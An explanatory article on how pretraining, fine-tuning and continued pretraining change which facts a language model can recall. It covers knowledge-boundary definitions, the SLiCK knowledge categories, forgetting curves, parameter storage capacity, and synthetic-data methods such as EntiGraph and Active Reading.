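# How Updating a Language Model Changes What It Knows

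## What it means for a language model to know a fact

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. If you ask one for the capital of France, it will almost certainly answer "Paris", although nobody typed that fact into it and it contains no list of capitals.

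A language model contains parameters, or weights, which are numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A model usually has billions of them, and training adjusts them. Every fact the model can produce without outside help depends on its weights, so changing them for any purpose may also change which facts it can produce. Developers often change the weights to bring a model up to date, correct it, or teach it a new task or tone of voice.

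The main kinds of training are:

- pretraining, the first and largest stage. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the token which really comes next gets a higher probability. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from this stage;
- continued pretraining, which applies the same method to an existing model and new text, such as a year's news or a company's documents;
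- fine-tuning, which uses a much smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the answers the developer wants;
- post-training, the umbrella term for all the training after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning and also reinforcement learning, where the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

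Researchers test what a model's weights alone can supply by asking closed-book questions, which the model must answer without a search engine or documents in the prompt (the text a user gives it). If a chatbot has access to search, a correct answer is weak evidence of what its weights can supply, because the answer may come from a web page that the system just found.

A correct closed-book answer doesn't show whether the model knows the fact or has only memorised a sentence. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes memorisation from knowledge, which it treats as information the model can use in other contexts and other words. A model that can only reproduce the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorised it.

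In an early test, from *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), a model knows a fact if the word it rates most probable correctly fills a blank, as in "Barack Obama was born in ___." But the model might give a different word when another sentence asks about the same birth, so two testers using different sentences could disagree about whether it knows the fact.

### Three boundaries and four types of knowledge

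One way out is to define a fact through all the ways of asking about it. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, did this and gave a formal meaning to the term "knowledge boundary", the line between the facts a given set of weights can produce and those it cannot. A later survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), extends their definition. Its notation is as follows:

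- $k$ is a piece of knowledge, for example that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and $\mathcal{K}$ is the whole of human knowledge;
- $Q_k$ is the set of all question-answer pairs $(q, a)$ that express $k$, in any wording;
- $\hat{Q}_k$ is the part of $Q_k$ that a tester actually tries;
- $\theta$ stands for the parameters of one particular model;
- $P_\theta(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model with those parameters answers $q$ with $a$. For an answer of several tokens it is the product of the token probabilities, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72;
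- $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. Yin and colleagues put it above 0.5, which makes a passing answer more probable than all other answers together. The survey leaves the value open.

The survey then draws three boundaries, each enclosing the one before it. The outward boundary contains the facts for which the model gives the correct output on every pair in $\hat{Q}_k$. This is the part an observer can see. The parametric boundary contains every fact that at least one pair in $Q_k$ would elicit, whether or not anyone has tried that pair. The universal boundary contains everything people know that can be written as a question and answer.

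Four types of knowledge follow from these lines.

Prompt-agnostic known knowledge passes on every tested wording:

$$K_{\text{PAK}} = \{k \in \mathcal{K} \mid \forall (q,a) \in \hat{Q}_k:\ P_\theta(a \mid q) > \varepsilon\}$$

Prompt-sensitive known knowledge passes on some wording and fails on at least one that the tester tried. A model might name Canberra when the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and answer "Sydney" when the question is where the Australian government sits:

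$$K_{\text{PSK}} = \{k \in \mathcal{K} \mid (\exists (q,a) \in Q_k:\ P_\theta(a \mid q) > \varepsilon) \wedge (\exists (q,a) \in \hat{Q}_k:\ P_\theta(a \mid q) < \varepsilon)\}$$

Model-specific unknown knowledge is something people know but no wording will get out of this model, such as the name of a village councillor who never appeared in its training text:

$$K_{\text{MSU}} = \{k \in \mathcal{K} \mid \forall (q,a) \in Q_k:\ P_\theta(a \mid q) < \varepsilon\}$$

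Model-agnostic unknown knowledge has no valid question-answer pair at all, because nobody knows the answer:

$$K_{\text{MAU}} = \{k \in \mathcal{K} \mid Q_k = \emptyset\}$$

What Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday would be a case. The survey also discusses ambiguous and contested questions under this heading.

A tester only ever has $\hat{Q}_k$, the wordings tried so far, rather than all of $Q_k$. One success is enough to put a fact inside the parametric boundary. Failure on every tested wording is much less conclusive, because the fact may be absent or may be prompt-sensitive, and the two differ only in whether some untried wording would succeed.

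The survey acknowledges that it does not formally define $k$, which it calls a debatable topic. Instead, it represents knowledge only by the questions and answers that express it. It also acknowledges that it covers only what people already know, so its scheme excludes anything new that a model works out.

### Some wording or every wording

Under the parametric boundary, a model knows a fact if it answers correctly for at least one wording of the question, while the outward boundary requires a correct answer for every wording tested. A model that answers correctly for three of five wordings therefore knows the fact by the first standard but not by the second.

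This can be written as a pair of scores. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers wording $j$ of question $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. Over $N$ questions:

$$A_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j c_{ij} \qquad A_{\text{strict}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j c_{ij}$$

Adding another wording can only raise the first score and lower the second, if it changes them at all, so the gap between the two scores tends to widen as more wordings are tested.

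How many facts a model knows depends very much on whether knowing a fact means answering correctly in at least one wording of a question or in all of them. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one model paraphrase benchmark questions, discarded any paraphrases that changed the meaning, and tested 13 models on the rest. They switched off random sampling, so any change in an answer came from the wording. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of questions correctly in the original wording, 49.2% in at least one wording, and 25.0% in all of them.

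Yin and colleagues found an even wider spread using an algorithm that changes a prompt step by step to make the correct answer more probable, with a penalty for drifting from the original meaning. On a test called KAssess, Meta's LLaMA2 scored 23.69% with one randomly chosen wording, 50.00% when a correct answer to any of the ready-made paraphrases counted, and 69.84% with optimised prompts.

Even when a model answers correctly in the original wording, some facts are less secure than others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, took items that a model had answered correctly and varied the phrasing, format, surrounding context and language. They also measured how far the model's internal state for each item moved in response. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, was tested under a kind of change not used to measure stability.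 It stayed correct 83.8% of the time on items with a stable internal state and 66.3% of the time on items with an unstable one. In one case, a model correctly named Nickelodeon as the network of the series *Zoey 101*, then switched to MTV when the conditions changed.

It follows that a test gives a lower bound on what the weights store. Nobody can try every wording, and even the right wording may fail to bring out an answer that the model has encoded. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a definition that does not wait for the model to produce the answer. They take pairs made up of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, score both with a function $S_M$ that uses information from the model $M$, and count how often the correct one wins:

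$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S_M(q,a) > S_M(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs. The scoring function can use the output probabilities or the model's intermediate computations. When it used the intermediate computations, it ranked the right answer first for 9% of questions even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

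The lower bound holds only if correct answers do not come from luck or from hints in the prompt. A search for better prompts could easily introduce such hints, since it steers towards the answer. Yin and colleagues checked for this by running their search on false statements, which no model should "know". LLaMA2 produced the false answer for 3.41% of them, hardly more than the 3.30% it produced with ordinary paraphrases. True-or-false questions were much less reliable, as LLaMA2 accepted 36.46% of the false statements in at least one wording. A "yes" is therefore weak evidence of a stored fact, and researchers in this field mostly ask for the answer itself.

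### Sorting facts with SLiCK

Definitions that cover all possible wordings are no use for labeling 80,000 questions. Many studies of updating rely instead on SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) devised in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* to identify which training examples would be new to a model. They worked with PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained.

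Such a model does not reliably treat a question as something to answer. The method therefore uses few-shot prompts, which begin with a few solved examples for the model to continue. For a question about somebody's occupation, the prompt first lists four other people with their occupations. The steps for each question are:

1. Put together ten different prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples of the same kind of question.
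2. For each prompt, take one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This is temperature zero, or $T = 0$.
3. For each prompt, also take 16 answers at $T = 0.5$, where chance plays a part and less probable tokens sometimes come up.
4. Compare all 170 answers with the reference answer.

The share of correct answers estimates $P_{\text{Correct}}(q, a; M, T)$, the chance that model $M$ gives answer $a$ to question $q$ at temperature $T$. The category depends on both the 10 greedy answers and the 160 sampled ones.

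| Category | Formula | Correct greedy answers | Correct sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) = 1$ | 10 of 10 | any number |
| MaybeKnown | $0 < P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) < 1$ | 1 to 9 | any number |
| WeaklyKnown | $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) = 0$ and $P_{\text{Correct}}(T>0) > 0$ | 0 | at least 1 of 160 |
| Unknown | $P_{\text{Correct}}(T \geq 0) = 0$ | 0 | 0 |

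Suppose we test a model on the invented fact that Anna Corvin designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery, and "Anna Corvin" appears in 4 of its 10 greedy answers and 52 of its 160 sampled answers. Then $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) = 4/10 = 0.4$ and $P_{\text{Correct}}(T>0) = 52/160 = 0.325$. The fact is MaybeKnown because the first figure lies between 0 and 1. The second figure would matter only if all ten greedy answers were wrong. The fact would then be WeaklyKnown if "Anna Corvin" appeared in at least one of the 160 sampled answers, and Unknown if it appeared in none.

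This also happens with real questions. When Gekhman and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, its greedy answer was sometimes Punta Gorda, which is right, and sometimes Belmopan, the national capital. They labelled 81,700 questions for training, of which 19,528 were HighlyKnown and 27,673 were Unknown.

The best argument for the categories is that they also predict which questions the model will answer correctly after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a natural mix of other facts, with training stopped at its best point, the model correctly answered 98.0% of the HighlyKnown test questions, 67.6% of the MaybeKnown, 14.1% of the WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of the Unknown, so the Unknown label is wrong for only a few facts.

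Some of those errors are due to chance. If a model has a 1% chance of giving the right answer on each draw, and the draws are independent, it has a $0.99^{160}$, or about 20%, chance of missing all 160 times, and the fact would then count as Unknown. Gekhman and colleagues also found that when they used fewer than ten prompts, the model could answer more of the supposedly Unknown questions after fine-tuning.

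A model recalls a HighlyKnown fact correctly with all ten prompts, but those prompts differ only in their worked examples. The wording of the question stays the same, so the fact may still be prompt-sensitive in the survey's terms.

### What an update can do to a fact

All of these definitions except the universal boundary refer to one set of weights. The survey's definition uses $P_\theta$, SLiCK takes $M$ as an argument, and the ranking score depends on $S_M$. "The model knows this fact" is therefore a statement about particular weights. Once a developer changes them, the existing labels describe only the old version, and someone has to rerun the test. The universal boundary is defined without $\theta$ and moves when people learn something.

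An update can change a fact's status in five ways. The counts below continue the lighthouse example and are also made up. They show how many times "Anna Corvin" appears, first among 10 greedy answers and then among 160 sampled ones.

| What happens to the fact | Before | After | Change of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gains it | 0 and 0 | 10 and 153 | Unknown to HighlyKnown |
| The model loses it | 10 and 153 | 0 and 0 | HighlyKnown to Unknown |
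| It becomes easier to reach | 4 and 52 | 10 and 141 | MaybeKnown to HighlyKnown |
| It becomes harder to reach | 4 and 52 | 0 and 7 | MaybeKnown to WeaklyKnown |
| Another answer replaces it | 10 and 153 | 0 and 0, with "Tomas Reed" nearly every time | HighlyKnown to Unknown |

The same update can teach a model new facts and make it worse at recalling facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used SLiCK to label facts by how well a small Qwen model knew them, then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. It then answered 94.6% of the formerly Unknown facts correctly. On HighlyKnown facts held out of training, it scored 78.0%, compared with 95.8% in a second run without the Unknown facts.

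A model can also gain only partial knowledge of a fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that had learned new facts from repeated statements often gave roughly the right answer to questions that required using a fact, but their scores fell by 26 to 28 percentage points under strict marking. Models trained on varied examples of the same fact used it more precisely.

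Training can make a model better at using facts it already has, without giving it new information about them. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of their model on MaybeKnown facts and another on HighlyKnown ones, then tested both on different MaybeKnown questions. The copy trained on MaybeKnown facts scored 69.9%, and the other scored 60.1%. No subject or answer in the test appeared in the training data, so the training cannot have taught the model those facts.

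A fact that is still in the weights but harder to retrieve is difficult to tell from one that has been lost. Gekhman and colleagues say they treat the two together, so a wrong answer after fine-tuning may mean that the model has forgotten the fact or that it still encodes the fact but produces something else. In most of this research, "forgetting" means only that the model no longer correctly answers a question it used to get right.

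The label doesn't distinguish a replaced fact from a lost one. If the reference answer is still "Anna Corvin", a model whose answer is now always "Tomas Reed" gets the same label as one that has lost the fact and guesses, so the tester has to read the wrong answers to tell them apart. Gekhman and colleagues used real facts as new knowledge in their experiment to avoid mixing replacement with learning. They had considered made-up facts, such as Barack Obama being born in London, but a model that already has Honolulu as his birthplace would be changing an answer rather than learning a fact from scratch. Replacement is often the aim of an update, for example after a company appoints a new chief executive.

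### How far the line depends on the test

If what a model "knows" depends partly on the threshold, the prompts and the grader, a sceptic may doubt that the boundary between what it knows and doesn't know is a property of the model at all. Good evidence supports each part of this objection.

Papers set different thresholds for knowing a fact, even when they use the same labels, so a fact can easily count as known under one method and unknown under another. *When to Trust Context* (2025) adapts SLiCK by sampling 32 answers per question, and labels "St. Louis" as host of the 1904 Olympics Highly-Known because 28 of them were correct. The original method gives that label only if all the greedy answers are correct. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses just two classes, Known if at least one answer is correct and Unknown if none are. In *Knowledge Boundary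 Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) use entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words, with cut-offs of 40 and 170 that they chose themselves.

Prompts can raise or lower a model's score. Worked examples raised LLaMA2's score on KAssess from 23.69% to 32.03%. But in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026), ten examples lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on economics problems from 88.3% to 72.7%, even though the examples followed the formula the model needed to recall.

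SLiCK counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that failed this test and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more or less specific than the reference. Probability thresholds can also miss a right answer that has more than one wording. If a model gives "New York" and "New York City" a probability of 0.45 each, the right answer has a total probability of 0.9, but neither wording passes a threshold of 0.5.

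Researchers usually respond by comparing results instead of searching for the one true boundary. If the same questions, prompts, threshold and grader apply to two models, or to one model before and after an update, most of the distortion affects both results. Faghih and colleagues found some support for this approach. When they paraphrased the original questions, average accuracy typically changed by less than 5 percentage points and never by more than 7.3, and they judge that a single wording is still a sound basis for comparing models overall. Kaplan and colleagues' second training run is an example of such a comparison. The gap between 78.0% and 95.8% comes from two models that took the same test and differed in whether their training included unknown facts.

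This reply works for large differences over many questions, but is less convincing when two models are close. On KAssess, LLaMA2 was slightly ahead of Vicuna, a related fine-tuned model, with a single wording (23.69% against 23.21%). Vicuna was ahead when a correct answer to any paraphrase counted (51.15% against 50.00%), and LLaMA2 led by 12 points with optimised prompts. The reply hardly works for single facts. GPT-4.1's average on SimpleQA changed by 0.1 points when Faghih and colleagues took the majority verdict over all wordings, but for 13.9% of the questions that verdict differed from the one on the original wording. A claim that an update erased a particular fact should therefore rest on several wordings of the question, asked both before and after the update.

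The fixed test must also suit both versions of the model. A model fresh from pretraining may fail a plainly worded question because it has not learned the format. In Kaplan and colleagues' main run, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the training data, while the model was learning to answer questions. It fell only as the model began to learn the new facts. Comparing only the first and last scores would have missed part of the loss.

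## How models learn facts from running text

During pretraining, a model learns to predict a sentence such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" like any other text, with no label marking it as a fact to learn. Training on the sentence once is rarely enough for the model to answer a question about Canberra. Whether it ever can depends mostly on how often the fact appears and how much of the gain from each appearance remains by the next one.

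### What one exposure does

Each training step adjusts the model's weights once, using a batch of text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked individual facts through this process. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose intermediate versions and training text are public, and added passages about invented subjects to the batches, such as a government of Mars under a prime minister named Zorgon. Because the subjects were invented, the facts could not have appeared in OLMo's earlier training text.

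The experiment went as follows:

1. GPT-4 wrote 120 passages. For each one, the researchers prepared 15 test sentences with the ending left off: five copied from the passage, five reworded, and five that required combining several of its statements.
2. They put 40 passages into the training text once. Another 40 went in ten times, 100 steps apart, in identical wording. The last 40 followed the same schedule but with new wording each time.
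3. Ordinary pretraining then continued, and the researchers recorded the log probability of each correct ending at every step. This is the logarithm of the probability, so adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the probability by a fixed factor.

After each exposure, the correct endings quickly became more probable. Part of this gain faded while the model trained on other text, and the next exposure built on what remained. Copied sentences gained the most, and sentences that combined several statements gained the least.

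Chang and colleagues measured the gain and the fading separately. Let $\ell(q;\theta)$ be the log probability of the correct ending of test sentence $q$ under weights $\theta$. The gain from exposure $i$ is the rise from just before it to the highest point in the next 50 steps:

$$\mathcal{E}(q,i) = \ell(q;\theta_{\text{peak}}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{before } i})$$

The share of the total gain that survives $t$ steps after the last peak is:

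$$\mathcal{R}(q,t) = \frac{\ell(q;\theta_{\text{last peak}+t}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{start}})}{\ell(q;\theta_{\text{last peak}}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{start}})}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{start}}$ is the model's weights before any training on the passage. A value of 1 means that all of the gain remains, and 0 means that none does.

The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo gained more from each exposure to a fact than the 1-billion-parameter version. But the larger model gained no more per exposure after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that extra training text helps mainly by exposing the model to more facts, and to each fact more often.

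Repeating passages word for word produced larger jumps than rewording them, but the gains also faded faster. A thousand steps after the last exposures, the two groups of passages were at a similar level.

### Why rare facts may never accumulate

The surviving share fell along a nearly straight line when the researchers plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps. They call this a power law, although the relation they fit is logarithmic:

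$$\Delta\mathcal{R} \approx -a \log\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

The constant $a$ measures the speed of forgetting. For reworded passages and reworded test sentences, it was 0.23 in the version of OLMo trained on 500 billion tokens. The published figures fit a base-10 logarithm, so the model lost about 23% of the peak gain each time the number of steps grew tenfold. About 77% was left after 10 steps, 54% after 100 and 31% after 1,000. On this curve, nothing would remain after about 22,000 steps, or close to 90 billion tokens at about 4 million tokens per step.

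If a fact appears too rarely in the training text, the model loses what it gained from each appearance before the next one. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They hypothesize that it explains why models do badly on obscure facts however long they train.

A made-up example shows how strongly the gap matters. Suppose that each exposure multiplies the probability of the right answer by 1.2, that each gain fades along the curve above, and that the remainders add up in the log probability. The answer starts at 1%. After many exposures, its probability just before the next one settles at these levels:

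| Gap between exposures | Earlier exposures that still count | Their combined gain, in fresh exposures | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 222 | 21.9 | 54% |
| 1,000 steps | 22 | 2.0 | 1.4% |
| 5,000 steps | 4 | 0.3 | 1.05% |
| 25,000 steps | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The example simplifies, since Chang and colleagues measured fading after a run of ten exposures rather than for each exposure separately. They also extrapolated the zero point, because they followed the fading for 1,500 steps and the line reaches zero more than ten times further out. Their estimates of that point range from about 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens across the settings they tried with the larger model.

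The threshold depends on the training set-up as well as the fact. When the researchers cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure produced a larger gain, but that gain faded so much faster that the estimated thresholds fell to between 2 and 9 billion tokens. A developer who updates a model with small batches would therefore have to repeat each fact much more often.

Training on a fact may affect a model even if the fact never becomes probable enough for the model to give it as an answer. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, each in ten wordings. They tested whether the models could give the answer and whether they could tell if a proposed answer was right. The models could check an answer before they could produce it. With too little exposure, they almost never gave the right answer but still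 judged proposed answers well above chance.

### The plateau before recall

OLMo had been trained on at least 168 billion tokens before these experiments began. A model at the start of training also has to develop a way to look up facts. *How do language models learn facts?* examines this earlier stage by training a 44-million-parameter model on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home. The test sentences used wordings the model had not seen for that person, so memorising sentences would not have helped.

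Learning went through three phases. The model soon learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. Its score then stayed flat, at the best level possible from knowing those frequencies but nothing about any individual. It began to connect people with their own details only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

A language model's attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its feed-forward layers process each position and hold many of the associations between names and details. To complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", the model has to gather the parts of the name, find the place associated with it, and carry that information to the end of the sentence. Before the model learns to do this, an error in predicting "Shanghai" leads mostly to corrections at the wrong words, and very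 few at the name.

The researchers tested this by saving one model's attention patterns at several points in training and imposing them on a second model trained from scratch. The second model had no plateau when it used patterns saved after the first model's plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from very early in training than with untrained ones, probably because early attention goes to the words that indicate what kind of detail comes next, and little of it goes to the name.

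If a few people appear very often in the training text, the model develops its way of looking up facts sooner, but it then learns about the rare people more slowly. The researchers got better results by training first on a subset of the people and later on everyone equally. They propose similar schedules for larger models, but describe the evidence as preliminary and specific to this task.

### How much fits into a parameter

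A fixed set of weights can store only a limited number of facts, however well the training text presents them. Researchers estimate this capacity in bits, where one bit is enough information to choose between two equally likely options. Storing a person's birthplace takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits, if it is equally likely to be any of 200 cities.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of up to 20 million invented people and trained models of up to about half a billion parameters on them from scratch. From the errors a model still made, they calculated the minimum number of bits its weights must hold. Ignoring the name, one person comes to:

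$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

The factors are the numbers of possible pronouns, birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. When each fact came up 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the figure was about 1 bit. Most of this knowledge was usable in the sense of the previous section, since models fine-tuned on questions about half the people could answer questions about the other half.

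Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits. They trained small models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The number of bits memorised is the information in the data, $H(x)$, minus what is still needed to reconstruct the data with the model's help:

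$$\text{mem}(x,\theta) = H(x) - H(x \mid \theta)$$

Morris and colleagues gave each model more and more strings until the amount it memorized stopped rising. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds because training may not find the best possible weights.

The 3.6-bit estimate counts every token of a random string, whereas the 2-bit estimate counts only the facts in a biography, even though the model must also learn the English around them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for small models that memorise random labels. The number of bits stored per parameter evidently depends on the kind of data and training.

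With 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters has room for 14 billion bits. Dividing by 47.6 gives 294 million people with all their details. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. The same division under other conditions gives:

| Condition | Bits per parameter | People in a model with 7 billion parameters |
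|---|---|---|
| Random-string capacity | 3.6 | 529 million |
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 | 294 million |
| 1,000 exposures, then compression to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | 103 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 147 million |
| 100 exposures, with seven-eighths of the text junk | about 0.05 | 7 million |
| The same, with a marker on the useful text | about 0.5 | 74 million |

The junk in this experiment consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the model saw each of them less than once on average. It learned almost nothing about them, yet including them cut its capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20. Longer training restored most of that capacity. Junk that repeated the same thousand people did not reduce it. When a special token marked the start of each useful passage, capacity fell only by a factor of two, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting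 a website's name before its text could have the same effect in practice.

Real models resemble the lower rows of the table more than the upper ones, because much of the web consists of details that rarely recur. Their weights must also hold more than facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, for skills such as reasoning, and for language itself. Li argues that better training methods can shrink the shares for skills and language, but a founding year that can't be inferred from anything else takes up roughly 9 bits regardless of the method.

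### Why a few new documents teach little

A company that wants a model to learn its own documents faces nearly all of these difficulties. The documents may state each fact only once and in one wording, and a short training run shows the model each fact only a few times. Continued pretraining on the unaltered documents therefore tends to teach the model less than the company hoped.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They tested it on 4,609 questions with four options each, which it had to answer without the texts. The model scored 39.49% before this training and lower afterwards, even though the researchers had tuned the number of passes over the texts and the amount of general text mixed in. They suspect that heavy training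 on such narrow material damaged the model's general English, and that a single wording of each fact gave it too little to learn from.

Their remedy, EntiGraph, expands the documents before training:

1. GPT-4 reads a document and lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in it.
2. It takes these entities in pairs and in threes, and writes a new text on how they relate to each other in the document.
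3. The researchers continue pretraining on the new texts, mixed with general text.

EntiGraph turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million tokens of synthetic text, and training on that text raised accuracy to 56.22%. Giving the original model the relevant passages in its prompt raised accuracy to 60.35%, so training achieved about 80% of the improvement that the passages gave. Training on simple paraphrases improved accuracy much less, and the researchers stopped paraphrasing at 38 million tokens. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the same experiment and figures, so it is not an independent replication.

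The model's improvement can hardly come entirely from what GPT-4 already knew about the books, because GPT-4 scored only 51.30% without the texts.

It may seem odd that rewriting helps at all, since it adds no information. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple model in which knowledge is a network of entities and the source documents state only some of the links. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, a learner that memorises only what it reads never acquires the link between A and C. EntiGraph writes that link out. In the simple model, the share of links known after $t$ synthetic texts is roughly:

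$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of links that the documents state directly, and $C$ reflects how many further links can be worked out from them. Some links appear in the synthetic texts sooner than others. The chance that one new text supplies a link of type $k$ is $a_k$, and $\mu(k)$ is the share of links of that type. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then slowly, and levels off once the texts state everything the documents imply. A curve of this shape fits the measured scores well, though the researchers chose its constants to match them.

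### Restating a document in many forms

Paraphrases tend to present a fact in the same way. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model propose ways to study each document, such as a timeline for a historical period or a set of self-test questions, and then write training text in each form.

They compared methods on 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Each synthetic method produced about 4 billion words from the relevant articles. The model was again an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

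| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original pretraining | 7.42% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.92% |
| Paraphrases | 25.74% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.87% |
| Active Reading, without information about the test | 63.33% |
| Active Reading, with the type of test described | 66.25% |
| No further training, articles in the prompt | 65.85% |

The two Active Reading rows differ only slightly, so most of the improvement came without information about the test. This matters because a method that tailors its text to the test could look better than it is.

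Lin and colleagues also found that Active Reading did not score higher just because its texts stated more of the answers. The synthetic questions and answers covered slightly more of the test but produced lower scores. Active Reading texts on the same article overlapped less in wording, which suggests that variety is the likelier cause, although the researchers did not isolate its effect.

Training did not always work as well as putting the documents in the prompt. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the best trained version scored 26.83%, while the untrained model with the filings in its prompt scored 44.36%. Both scored much higher on the questions that only asked for a piece of information, but the gap was about as wide (66.18% against 84.71%).

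Rewriting also seems to need little extra storage. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on varied biographies used their capacity slightly better than models trained on a single fixed text per person, because a model that sees the same sentences repeatedly uses some of its weights to memorise their structure.

### What replaying old data protects

Both groups mixed general pretraining text into their new material. This is called replay, and it is usually done to help the model keep what it has already learned. Training on new facts alone can quickly damage a model's knowledge of old ones, as the next section explains.

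In the biography experiments in *How do language models learn facts?*, the researchers used replay, adding old biographies to the training on new people. This left the model with more of its old knowledge at the end and helped it regain some of what it had lost. Replay did not prevent the sharp drop in old knowledge at the beginning, so stopping training early could still leave a model that had forgotten much and learned little.

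Lin and colleagues found that general text can help with the new facts too. When they added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set, recall of the original articles fell substantially. They then raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and used far more general text. In later runs, they kept the training on the target articles at 5,000 steps and increased the rest of the training until the target articles made up only 2.5% of the mix. Accuracy on NaturalQuestions, a more general test, first fell and then recovered. Accuracy on the target articles did the same, without any additional training on them.

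The model's mistakes in between were often close to the truth. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one version answered Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year. Such mistakes look more like trouble picking the right detail from a document than a general breakdown.

Lin and colleagues do not establish the cause. General text may restore an ability that recall depends on, or it may make the weights more receptive to new facts. Their runs also cannot fully isolate the effect of general text, because the amount of other restated Wikipedia text increased with it.

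Replay probably protects knowledge in two ways. When the replayed text contains a fact, the model sees that fact again, which on Chang and colleagues' curve restores some of the probability the fact had lost. The recovery in Lin and colleagues' runs suggests that replay also helps preserve facts that the general text does not mention. It is hard to say how much replay a rare old fact needs, because a random sample of old text will seldom contain it.

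### Training in order of time

A developer can also keep one model up to date by continuing its pretraining on new text each month. *TiC-LM* (2025) is a web-scale benchmark for this kind of training. When text is ordered by date, many mentions of an event come close together and then become scarce, rather than being spread across the whole training run as they are in shuffled text.

A minor election result might appear often enough in one month's text for the model to answer questions about it. The fading curve suggests that if later text rarely mentions the result, the model's recall of it will weaken with each new batch, and only replay or a new mention can restore it. The model would not forget the capital of Australia this way, because people write about it every month.

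Smaller experiments support parts of this account, showing that a model can stop producing a fact well before it has lost every trace of it. Davidson and colleagues taught their eight models invented facts, then continued training them on unrelated real ones. The models soon lost much of their ability to produce the invented answers. They could still judge proposed answers fairly well, and did so better if they were larger or had trained longer on the invented facts.

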